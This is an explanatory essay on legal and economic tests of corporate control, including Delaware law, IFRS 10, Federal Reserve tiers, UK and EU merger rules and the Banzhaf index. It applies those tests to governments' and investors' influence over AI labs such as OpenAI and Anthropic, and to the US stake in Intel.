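# How to Measure a State's Control over a Private Company, and Where a Frontier AI Lab Would Stand

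## What does it mean to control a company?

Control of a company is the ability to determine its important decisions, whether or not anyone uses it. Ownership is a legal claim on the company, usually in the form of shares. The two often go together, especially in small family firms, but they are routinely separate in large companies, and a state can have one entirely without the other. A government may hold a third of a company's shares and leave every decision to the managers. It may also own nothing and still determine, through a licence or a contract, what the company can sell and to whom.

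Company lawyers, competition authorities, courts, trade tribunals and statisticians use different tests to decide who controls a firm. The question now matters for frontier AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments want a say in what these labs build and release. Whether a given kind of influence amounts to control depends on the definition of control.

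### Shares, profits and decisions

The holder of an ordinary share is a legal owner of the company, receives part of the profits, and votes on who sits on the board of directors. Lawyers can divide these roles among different people. Suppose a bank holds all the shares in a brewery as trustee for two children. The bank is the registered owner, the children receive the profits, and a manager hired by the bank decides what to brew and which pubs to supply. Most people would hesitate between the bank and the manager if asked who controls the brewery. Few would name the children, even though only they profit from it.

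Economists have worried about this separation for almost a century. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting it in large corporations, in 1932. Berle and Means mainly feared that managers would enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, known as self-dealing, and they looked to the law for a remedy.

### The four stages of a decision

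"Making a decision" is itself several jobs. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the process into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone proposes a use of money or people;
- ratification, in which someone chooses the proposals that will go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the decision-makers did and rewards them accordingly.

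Fama and Jensen grouped proposing decisions and carrying them out as "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They called approving and monitoring decisions "decision control". This is narrower than control in the general sense, since a person who only approves and monitors cannot choose what comes up for approval.

Fama and Jensen focus on the people who bear the risk of profit and loss because they receive whatever is left once the firm has paid everyone else. Where the managers are not those people, Fama and Jensen expected the organisations that survive to separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. They found this separation in large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits. Where a few people both manage and approve, as in a family firm, they tend to hold the claim on profits too. Organisations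 that separate these roles have a board at the top that can hire, fire and pay the senior managers and ratify and monitor the important decisions. Shareholders generally keep a vote on a few matters, such as board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new share issues.

For measuring a state's control, the breakdown is more useful than the theory of survival because it lets us ask which step an outsider holds. If a company needs a licence for each foreign sale, the government has ratification over those sales, while the company still finds the customers and delivers the goods. A duty to report test results gives the government only some monitoring. Fama and Jensen did not cover such cases because they analysed only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts. A state can take a step in the process by statute without having any money in the company, whereas an investor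 has to bargain for it and normally has money at stake. Their reasons for expecting the approver to look after the investors therefore do not apply to a government.

### Formal and real authority

A right to approve may also mean little in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They cited the common observation that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. They attributed this gap between formal and real authority to differences in information.

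In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at first. Some are bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each side can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and no higher than 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because his proposal beats doing nothing and she cannot identify a better one. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can therefore expect

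*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term comes from the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the superior be informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%. She then makes the choice in 20% of cases and he makes it in 72%, although she could overrule him in every one. Now give him the formal right as well. With the same effort on both sides, the transfer can change the outcome only when both are informed, which is 18% of cases, and then only if they disagree. (Effort would in fact shift. In the model the subordinate works harder at finding projects when nobody can overrule him, and this is a main reason for delegating at all.)

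Aghion and Tirole found that real authority shifts towards subordinates when a superior has too much to supervise, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them intervenes. They also showed that a subordinate whose interests diverge enough from the superior's benefits from withholding information from her. An official who has the power to forbid the release of an AI model, but depends on the lab for every fact about it, is in much the same position as the uninformed superior. But in a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model where the superior can check the evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the disastrous option.

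Fama and Jensen were less inclined to think that boards simply approve whatever the chief executive proposes. They thought that a chief executive who seems to dominate a company has more often learned to work with its approval system than suppressed it, and they pointed to regular press reports of boards removing such executives. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a board needs much less detailed knowledge to dismiss a chief executive than to choose well among projects. It can approve nearly every proposal and still have a power of dismissal that the chief executive must take into account.

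### Directing, vetoing and holding a power in reserve

The power to direct is the ability to make a firm do something it would not have chosen. The power to veto is the ability to stop it from doing something, without being able to choose what it does instead. For example, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California led to safety commitments, including one that gave the nonprofit at the top of the group a veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit can use that veto to keep a model off the market, but the veto alone does not let it order the company to train a different one.

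How much control a veto gives depends on what it covers. A veto on winding up the company is a protective right, which guards an investor's money without giving the investor a say in running the business. A veto over the business plan, the budget or the appointment of senior managers gives its holder influence over almost everything the firm does. The law firm Ashurst's guide *EU merger control* notes that European competition lawyers often call this "negative control".

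Some powers can be used only after a company has acted. Aghion and Tirole described "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can halt it later, at some loss to herself. She will halt it only when letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it, so she does not act on smaller objections. A government that can order a product off the market but does not approve it beforehand has roughly this kind of power.

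Many tests of control count the power to control a company, whether or not anyone uses it. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which reserves some government contracts for small firms, treats two firms as affiliates if one can control the other. Under the regulation, printed in eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, actual use is irrelevant "so long as the power to control exists". The European Commission's proposal for the EU merger regulation, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, likewise defined control by "the possibility of exercising decisive influence". Managers who know that a shareholder can dismiss them will tend to do what that shareholder wants without being told, so a record of interventions would not distinguish that shareholder from one with no interest in the company. But a test that counts only legal powers can also miss influence, because a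 company may go along with a government request that has no legal power behind it.

### Five decisions at an AI lab

Control over a firm's "important decisions" has to mean control over specific decisions. For a frontier AI lab, the five that matter most are what to build, when to deploy it, whom to sell to, whom to hire and what to publish. Deciding what to build includes choosing which models to train, for which abilities and with how much computing power. Deployment covers both public release and the earlier step of letting the lab's own staff use a model. Publication includes research papers, safety findings and, for some labs, the trained model itself. An outsider might control one of these decisions without having a say in the others.

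Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which a board of directors selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage the employees. All five decisions therefore tend to begin with the executives and the researchers under them, and the board's strongest power over any of them is the power to replace the leadership. So it matters a good deal who picks the board, and at the two best-documented labs that power does not depend on who owns the largest stake. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the foundation held 26% of the company at the October 2025 restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sits on the foundation's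 board, so he is among those who approve what he proposes. This fits Fama and Jensen's expectation that boards would include top managers, because top managers have the information.

Anthropic has divided votes and profits further. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, describes a class of stock that lets an independent trust elect a majority of the directors, and a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote. Neither carries any claim on profits. The company's "strategic business partners" mostly hold a third kind of stock, which has a claim on profits but almost no vote. By the time the public offering closed in November 2026, the trust elected four of the seven directors and the general vote elected three, while Amazon and Google held about 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock without general votes, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026),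 a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus. Commentators still disagree about who controls the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

Suppliers of computing power have a different kind of leverage, which comes from their contracts. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Supply and financing contracts determine when the company can draw money, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. These terms most directly affect decisions about what to build, since a lab cannot train a model without the machines. Zinner points out that the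 existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Why the answers differ

Different institutions test for control for different reasons. Company law identifies controllers largely to protect minority shareholders, because someone who can determine a firm's decisions can also make it sell goods cheaply to another business they own. Competition authorities want to know whether two former rivals will now act as one. National statisticians have to decide whether a body's debts belong in the public accounts, and courts may have to decide whether the state is responsible for what a company did. A mistake has different consequences in each case, so the thresholds can reasonably differ, and a finding under one test does not settle the matter under another.

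Even a single statute may use several measures of control. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), US law required that an American airline organised as a corporation have a president who was a US citizen, and that at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers be US citizens. US citizens also had to own or control at least 75% of its stock and have "actual control" of the airline. The Department of Transportation was at the time proposing to reinterpret "actual control", which might have changed an airline's status even if nobody had bought or sold a share.

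The small-business rule shows how broadly control can be defined to suit a purpose. The SBA adds together the size of all affiliated firms so that a large group cannot win reserved contracts through a small member. If several shareholders have roughly equal minority stakes that are together large, the agency presumes that each of them controls the company unless they can show otherwise. *SBA Affiliation Rules*, a post on the legal blog SmallGovCon, reports a case in which a bidder for a navy contract and about twenty other firms held equal stakes in a company called Valley Indemnity. The agency's local office presumed that the bidder controlled the company with its 4.16% stake. By that reasoning, about twenty firms each controlled Valley Indemnity at once. This poorly describes who ran the company, but the office only needed to decide whether the bidder was small.

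## How do company, accounting and banking law decide who controls a firm?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Intel are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's definition of control applies to them directly. Three other tests are useful for comparison: the definition in US securities law, the one accountants use to decide which companies belong in a group's accounts, and the one the US Federal Reserve applies to investments in banks. The four tests differ mainly in how much besides votes counts towards control.

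### Delaware's one-third floor

Ordinary shareholders in a Delaware company may act in their own interest. A controlling stockholder owes duties to the company and the other shareholders, and if it does a deal with the company, a court may ask whether the terms were fair. American courts long treated control without a majority as a question of fact. J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, traces this approach in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) to 1912, when the US Supreme Court found that Union Pacific controlled another railway with between 37.5% and 46% of its stock. Laster also describes a later case in which a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft with only about 11%. Guth was its president and chairman, and the judge doubted that more than a couple of directors would have dared to question him. However, another Delaware judge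 decided that a 46% holder did not control its company.

In March 2025 the state legislature replaced this case-by-case approach with a definition. Under Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), a controlling stockholder is someone who, together with affiliates and associates, meets at least one of these conditions:

- it owns or controls a majority of the votes for the board, or for directors who hold most of the board's votes;
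- it has the right, by contract or otherwise, to have people of its own choosing elected to a majority of the board;
- it has power equivalent to a majority owner's, because it has at least one-third of the votes and also the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

The right to choose most of the board covers holders such as the OpenAI Foundation, which has a minority of the shares but appoints every director. Lawyers sometimes shorten the one-third condition. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026), for example, describes it as a third of the votes plus the capacity to exercise managerial authority, but the legal text also requires the two together to amount to a majority owner's power. A chief executive with 40% of the votes might well meet the condition, while a passive investor with the same stake would not.

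Nobody outside these conditions counts as a controlling stockholder under the act, although several holders who act together by agreement can qualify as a group. So a state could hold 30% of the votes, appoint a third of the board and be the company's biggest customer without being a controller. Courts used to decide afterwards whether an investor had been in control. *Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that an investor can now choose in advance to avoid being a controller, by staying below a third of the votes while still using persuasion, votes and a few board seats to influence the company.

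Supporters of the change wanted predictability and fewer lawsuits, and a fixed threshold helps with both. Laster objects that other American statutes that use control for similar purposes look instead at who in fact determines what the company does, and that when they use a voting threshold, it is usually 25% or lower. Delaware's own takeover statute presumes control from 20%. A 25% holder is therefore presumed to be in control under that statute, but under the new rule it cannot be unless it can choose most of the board.

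On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the act, including its application to past transactions, as Perla, Smith and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Two later decisions concerned the act's "safe harbours", procedures that protect a deal from challenge when some of the people behind it have a conflict of interest. In June the Court of Chancery gave directors who meet stock-exchange independence standards a strong presumption that they have no such conflict, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*. In August it considered for the first time whether a particular deal qualified for a safe harbour. It refused protection at that early stage of the case but dismissed most of the directors from the suit, as Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on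 Amended Section 144* (2026) explains.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the definition reaches. Some professors think that it only settles who can use the safe harbours and that people who were controllers under the old case law remain so. A reply to them, *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), calls that claim "jaw-dropping". The text gives some support to both sides, since the definitions apply "for purposes of this section" but the sentence that excludes everyone else is unqualified. In May 2026 Laster (2026), in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, mentioned in a footnote a "hard one-third floor" below which the statute precludes control. The law firm commentary Foley's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc* (2026) takes this as a sign that the exclusion is general. That reading is probably right, but the footnote did not decide the point, because the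 lawsuit was old enough to fall under the previous law.

### Control "by contract, or otherwise"

US securities law sets no minimum shareholding for control, so a controller need not own any shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, which Casemine reprints, defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, or to have someone else direct them. That power can be held through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise".

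Congress deliberately left "control" undefined when it passed the securities acts of 1933 and 1934. According to Laster's history, a House report explained that it would be difficult or impossible to list the many ways of exerting actual control. One congressman wanted the law to catch "the man who stands behind the scenes", meaning whoever gives orders to the person nominally in charge. The Commission adopted its uniform definition in 1948 and has barely changed it since. Someone who controls a company can be liable when that company breaks the securities laws, so a narrow definition would have encouraged people to avoid liability by acting through intermediaries.

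The drawback is that lawyers applying the rule look at shareholdings, offices, contracts and the company's history, but often cannot be sure what a court will decide. The words "or otherwise" are the hardest to apply to a state. They are broad enough, at least in principle, to include a threat to withdraw a licence or a subsidy. But the power must be to direct management and policies. If a government can only block sales to one country, the managers still run the company.

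The rule for reviewing foreign purchases of American businesses, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, goes further. It covers the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it, and lists a special share as a possible source of that power. Someone with power over a few important matters can therefore control a company under it without running the whole company.

### Power and returns in the accounts

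Accountants have a more practical problem. If one company controls another, it must add the other's assets, debts, income and expenses to its own in a single set of group accounts. International Financial Reporting Standard 10, which companies in many countries outside the United States follow, makes this depend on three elements. Under IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10*, an investor controls a company when it has

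- power over the company;
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement with the company;
- the ability to use that power to affect the size of those returns.

"Power" here means existing rights that give the investor the current ability to direct the company's relevant activities, which are those that significantly affect the company's returns. At an AI lab, these would presumably include doing research, buying computing power and selling access to models. Returns are variable if they depend on how well the company does. The standard counts dividends and changes in share value, but also benefits such as access to proprietary knowledge, which a state might value more than a dividend. The required link between power and returns excludes agents, such as a fund manager who makes every decision for the benefit of clients in return for an ordinary fee. Such a manager does not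 control the companies in the fund.

IFRS 10 requires both power over a firm and returns from it, so most regulators do not count as controlling the firms they regulate. A ministry that can forbid a lab to release a model has some power over an important activity, but it does not share in the lab's profits as an investor would. A state investment fund with non-voting shares receives returns but has no power over the lab. Neither would include the lab in its accounts, even if the ministry's orders shaped everything the lab did. This is sensible for accounts, whose readers want to know which assets and debts a group has at its disposal, but it makes the standard a poor guide to political power.

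The standard also disregards protective rights, such as a veto on winding up the company, because they concern fundamental changes to the business or apply only in exceptional circumstances. A lender may have the right to stop a borrower from taking risks that would endanger the loan, or to seize assets after a default. A minority shareholder may have the right to approve unusually large capital spending or an issue of new shares. In each case, someone else still directs the ordinary activities that produce the returns. A holder with only protective rights therefore does not have power over the company and does not prevent another investor from having it.

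Whether a right is protective depends on the company's business as well as the right's wording. A veto over new products might apply only in exceptional circumstances at a cement company that rarely changes what it sells. At a lab that releases several models a year, a veto over each release would affect its main activity, and an accountant would find it much harder to classify as protective.

### The Federal Reserve's tiers

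American banking law restricts who may control a bank. An investor controls a bank if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. That last phrase caused difficulty for decades, and Arnold & Porter (2020) describe guidance, policy statements and precedents, some not public, that left investors unsure whether they would be found to control a bank.

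On 30 January 2020 the Federal Reserve's board unanimously approved a rule with tiered presumptions of control. The table gives the rule's main limits, drawing on Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control”* (2020) for board seats and Covington's *The Federal Reserve’s Final Control Rule* (2020) for business ties. An investor that exceeds any one limit in its column is presumed to control the company.

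| | Under 5% of votes | 5–9.99% | 10–14.99% | 15–24.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's share of directors | Under half | Under a quarter | Under a quarter | Under a quarter |
| Investor's representative as board chair | No limit | No limit | No limit | None |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenues or expenses | No limit | Under 10% | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| Investor's people among senior managers | No limit | One at most, and not as chief executive | One at most, and not as chief executive | None |
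| Contractual limits on management | No agreement to manage the company | No right that significantly restricts management's discretion | No right that significantly restricts management's discretion | No right that significantly restricts management's discretion |

The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have before it counts as controlling the company. An investor with 4% of the votes can buy half of what the company sells without triggering the limit on business ties. With 7% of the votes, its purchases must stay under 10% of the company's revenues, and with 16% of the votes, under 2%. At 25%, the votes alone are enough for control.

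This makes the rule the closest of the four tests to a scale, but it does not combine different kinds of influence into a score. An investor with 14% of the votes, a fifth of the directors and 4% of the company's revenues stays within the limits, while the rule presumes that an investor with 5% of the votes, no directors and 10% of the revenues is in control. Many people would think the first investor had at least as much influence. The investor can also contest the presumption, and the Board then considers the evidence before issuing a final order, under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). If the Board finds a controlling influence, it can order the investor to end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it.

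The bank test also presumes that a company controls another if it consolidates it under American accounting rules, however few votes it holds (Mayer Brown, 2020). An investor with 30% of the votes and no right to choose most of the board automatically controls a bank under federal banking law, but Delaware's statute does not allow a court to call the same investor a controlling stockholder.

### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

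All of these tests use a voting threshold or take votes into account, but the same percentage can give a holder very different amounts of power, partly because turnout varies. In *Guilbeau*, Laster considered a meeting where holders of 80% of the shares vote, which is about normal, and a proposal needs a majority of the shares present. A holder with 35% then needs only 13% of the other votes to win, while its opponents need 91%. With 26.4%, the holding of the investor Cleveland Avenue in that case, the figures are 27% and 76%. With 10%, they are 44% and 59%.

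Laster dismissed the claim that Cleveland Avenue had controlled the packaging company Footprint when the company raised new money. He thought Cleveland Avenue's block of shares looked dominant on the arithmetic alone, but other large shareholders could offset its votes, it had chosen only one of ten directors, and a shareholder agreement bound it to vote for an agreed board. So a holder's strength depends a good deal on how the remaining shares are distributed, which its own percentage cannot show.

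The Banzhaf index, proposed by the American lawyer John Banzhaf in the 1960s, is one way to take this into account. A shareholder is decisive in a coalition if the coalition has enough votes to win but would lose without that shareholder. The index counts how often each shareholder is decisive across all possible winning coalitions.

Suppose four shareholders, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a decision needs more than half the votes. There are seven winning coalitions:

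| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* | 70% | *A*, *B* |
| *A*, *C* | 60% | *A*, *C* |
| *A*, *B*, *C* | 90% | *A* |
| *A*, *B*, *D* | 80% | *A*, *B* |
| *A*, *C*, *D* | 70% | *A*, *C* |
| *B*, *C*, *D* | 60% | *B*, *C*, *D* |
| All four | 100% | Nobody |

*A* is decisive in five coalitions, *B* and *C* in three each, and *D* in one. Dividing each count by the total of twelve gives them about 42%, 25%, 25% and 8% of the voting power. If *C* is a state with 20% of the shares, it has as much power as *B*, the private investor with 30%, because *C*'s votes would turn a losing side into a winning one wherever *B*'s would.

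Voting power can also be read as a probability. For any one shareholder, the other three can vote in eight ways. If each of them votes yes or no by coin toss, *A*'s vote settles the outcome five times in eight, *B*'s and *C*'s three times in eight, and *D*'s one time in eight.

Changing the voting rule changes the result even if nobody trades a share. If the decision needs two-thirds of the votes, *A* is still decisive five times and *B* three times, but *C* drops to one, the same as *D*. *A* also gains a veto, because the other three together have only 60%.

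IFRS 10 reaches a similar conclusion without using the Banzhaf index. In one of its examples, an investor has 45% of the votes, two others have 26% each, and three more have 1% each. The investor with 45% does not have power, because the two 26% holders can together outvote it. The Banzhaf index would give each of the three large shareholders a third of the power and the small ones none.

The index has serious limits as a measure of a state's control. It treats every coalition as equally likely, although a ministry and a hostile activist fund may never vote together. It also leaves out turnout, promises to vote a certain way, and who decides what comes to a vote. It does not count powers outside the shareholders' meeting, such as contracts, licences and the right to appoint managers.

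The index can be badly wrong for a company with many small shareholders, because it treats each vote as a coin toss. Suppose a state holds 10% of the shares and 9,000 other people hold 0.01% each. If those people voted at random, their yes votes would nearly always total between 43% and 47% of all the shares. The state's 10% would then settle almost every vote, so the index gives the state nearly all the power. But Laster cites research that both private and institutional investors vote with management about 90% of the time, and when they do, a 10% holder cannot change the result. The index is much more informative for a company with a handful of large owners whose alliances are open, and it is best to recalculate it for each kind of decision.

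### The US government's stake in Intel

The US government's stake in Intel is a real case on which to try all four tests, and its terms are of wider interest because state stakes in AI labs have also been proposed. On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Department of Commerce for about $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that $5.7 billion of this was money due under an existing grant agreement, paid early. The remaining $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, another federal chip programme, and Intel put the corresponding shares into escrow for release as the payments arrived. Intel's announcement put the whole stake at 9.9% and described it as passive, with no board seat or other governance or information rights.

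The government also promised to vote as Intel's board recommends on nominees and proposals. It may vote freely on three kinds of matter: actions that would breach the agreement, proposals that would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, and proposals that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal. The law can also override the promise. The government received warrants, which let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

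Under Delaware's statute, the government is not a controlling stockholder of Intel, because it has far less than one-third of the votes and cannot choose a majority of the directors. Its promise to normally vote with the board strengthens Intel's existing leadership. In Laster's example of a meeting with 80% turnout, opponents of a 10% holder need 59% of the remaining votes. A shareholder who wants to defeat a board proposal at Intel normally needs roughly that share, rather than just over half. Intel told investors that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence.

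The government would not control Intel under IFRS 10 either, though for a different reason. Intel reports under American rules, so this is only a comparison. The government has variable returns, because the value of its shares depends on how Intel performs. But it has no current ability to direct research, investment or sales, so it lacks power. The exceptions to its voting promise mostly look like protective rights, because they preserve the deal the government made. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is somewhat broader, since Intel, as a large chip supplier, could have many reasons to want to change that relationship.

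The Federal Reserve's table, if applied outside banking, is less reassuring. At 9.9%, the government is just inside the 5–9.99% column. It has no directors and no stated right to place managers. Applying the limit on business ties would require knowing what share of Intel's revenues comes from federal purchases. The warrants are the doubtful item, because they make selling the foundry business expensive for Intel's other shareholders, though they don't forbid it. If Intel's shares stood at $40, for example, the government could buy 240.5 million of them at half price, a gain of about $4.8 billion. An official could reasonably ask whether that significantly restricts management's discretion over a major strategic decision. If the official decided that it did, the government would be presumed to control Intel. Using all the warrants would also raise the stake to roughly 14%, which falls in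 the next column, where the limit on business ties is twice as strict.

That leaves the securities-law definition, under which the shares are only part of the evidence. The government's shares give it little power to direct Intel's policies, particularly because it has promised to follow the board. But Intel warned its investors that the government also has "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company, and that these powers, together with the stake, could limit its ability to pursue future deals. Most of the government's leverage over Intel lies outside its shareholding, whereas at US Steel the government holds a golden share that itself carries vetoes.

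Documents from a lawsuit suggest that this leverage was strong. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the shareholder Richard Paisner is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the stake. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), citing the magazine *WIRED*, reports that Commerce told Intel the deal was not a negotiation, and that Intel gave up the shares for grants it had already won. If the account is right, the government owned none of Intel when it determined one of the company's most important decisions of the year.

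Older Delaware law let a court treat an investor as a controller for a single deal if the investor had actually controlled the board's decision on it. This was called "transaction-specific control", and threats counted as evidence of it. In a case about the company Lynch, the judges noted that directors from its 43% shareholder, Alcatel, had told the board, "You have to do what we tell you." The 2025 definition has no separate category for control over a single deal. If the one-third floor is as strict as Laster's footnote suggests, proof that Commerce forced the deal on Intel would not make the government a controlling stockholder.

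## How do competition authorities tell influence from control?

An official who can press a company into one deal but cannot run the company does not fit Delaware's definition of control well. UK merger law has a category for roughly this kind of power, at least when an investor or supplier holds it. Its lowest level of control is the ability to affect a company's policy, and the ability to determine that policy is a separate, higher level. EU merger law uses a single threshold, which an investor can cross by holding certain vetoes. In March 2025 the UK competition authority applied its test to Microsoft and OpenAI.

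### Three levels in the United Kingdom

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, two businesses merge when they come under common ownership or common control. The guidance of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes three levels of control:

- material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy materially without determining it;
- de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy without a majority of its votes;
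- a controlling interest, which generally means more than half of the votes.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its budget, business plan, major investments and choice of senior managers. Someone can have material influence even if they have never used it and have no say in daily operations. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, so a company that buys into another in stages could face three reviews.

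A holder of more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which companies often need for big steps such as selling important assets. The CMA is likely to treat that power as material influence, even if one person owns all the other shares. Below 25%, it looks for further evidence, including turnout at recent meetings. If holders of 80% of the votes usually take part, a 22% holder casts 27.5% of the votes and can block a special resolution in practice. The CMA has rarely found material influence below 15%.

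The guidance also covers some less formal kinds of influence. Other shareholders may defer to an investor with great expertise in the industry. A company may also become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor, and the CMA can take this into account even if the investor has done nothing.

Loans and supply contracts can also give influence over a company. A lender might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy, or a supplier might threaten to withhold an important input that the company cannot easily buy elsewhere. But the Competition Appeal Tribunal held in a 2013 case about Eurotunnel that economic dependence, exclusivity and close relations are not enough unless they give the other party the ability to influence strategic commercial decisions. For instance, a bakery may depend completely on its electricity supplier,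 but the supplier normally has no say in what the bakery makes.

### Decisive influence and the vetoes that confer it

Under the EU test, someone controls a company if they have the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it. The European Commission's guidance on the test, the Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice (2008), adds that this possibility must be effective. A shareholder can have sole control either because it can determine strategic decisions or because it alone can veto them. Two or more shareholders have joint control if each can block strategic decisions, since they must then agree with one another.

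The Commission treats a veto as control because its holder can threaten deadlock. If a company cannot adopt a budget without one investor's consent, the other investors have to revise it until that investor accepts. The notice distinguishes the main kinds of veto as follows.

| Veto over | Does it confer control? |
|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | Usually |
| The budget | Usually, because the budget sets the limits of the company's activities and investments |
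| The business plan | It can be enough alone if the plan gives detailed aims and measures, but not if it contains only general declarations |
| Major investments | It depends on how large an investment must be to need approval, and on how much investment matters in the industry |
| Technology or new product lines | It can be an important factor where these are central to competition |
| Changes to the company's statutes, or to its capital | No, this is normal protection for an investor |
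| Sale or winding-up of the company | No, this is normal protection for an investor |

A single veto from the upper part of the table may be enough to give an investor control, depending on its exact wording and the company's business. Suppose a lab regularly spends $2 billion on a data centre. A veto over investments above $1 billion would let an investor influence how the lab grows, while a veto that starts at $100 billion would mainly protect the investor against a reckless gamble. The vetoes in the lower part of the table resemble the protective rights that accountants disregard.

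The Commission also considers whether shareholders can form different majorities. If three shareholders each hold a third of the votes and choose a third of the board, and decisions need a simple majority, none of them has control. Any two can outvote the third, and the pair can change from one decision to the next.

A budget veto can thus amount to control under EU law, whereas in the UK it would normally be evidence of material influence, because de facto control there requires the ability to determine policy. Under the EU test, control also does not change when a shareholder with sole power to block decisions gains sole power to impose them. The Commission reasons that the shareholder's incentives stay the same, which makes sense for merger review. But a measure of state control that followed this rule would miss an important difference, because a state that can choose a lab's next model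 has much more power than one that can only reject it.

### Microsoft's three sources of influence

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. By the time the CMA decided the case, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

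Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since first investing in 2019. The CMA had not reviewed that investment, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK at the time, and by 2023 it was too late. The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. It later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its position over five "critical inputs", which the published decision does not name.

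Microsoft's first source of influence was its money, which gave it little formal power over OpenAI's management. It had no right to appoint a director, and its vetoes were generally the usual protections for a financial investor. Earlier agreements had let it choose a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but it never did. Yet the companies' internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy.

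OpenAI complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring to gain influence on other matters. In a footnote, the CMA classed the right as a type of investor protection, but thought that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. This suggests that a protective right covering only exceptional events can become a bargaining tool when the company badly needs consent to one of them.

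By early 2025 OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's money. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors, and banks had given it a large credit facility. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, and Microsoft had given up its short-lived right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

Microsoft's second source of influence over OpenAI was computing power. For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, and OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

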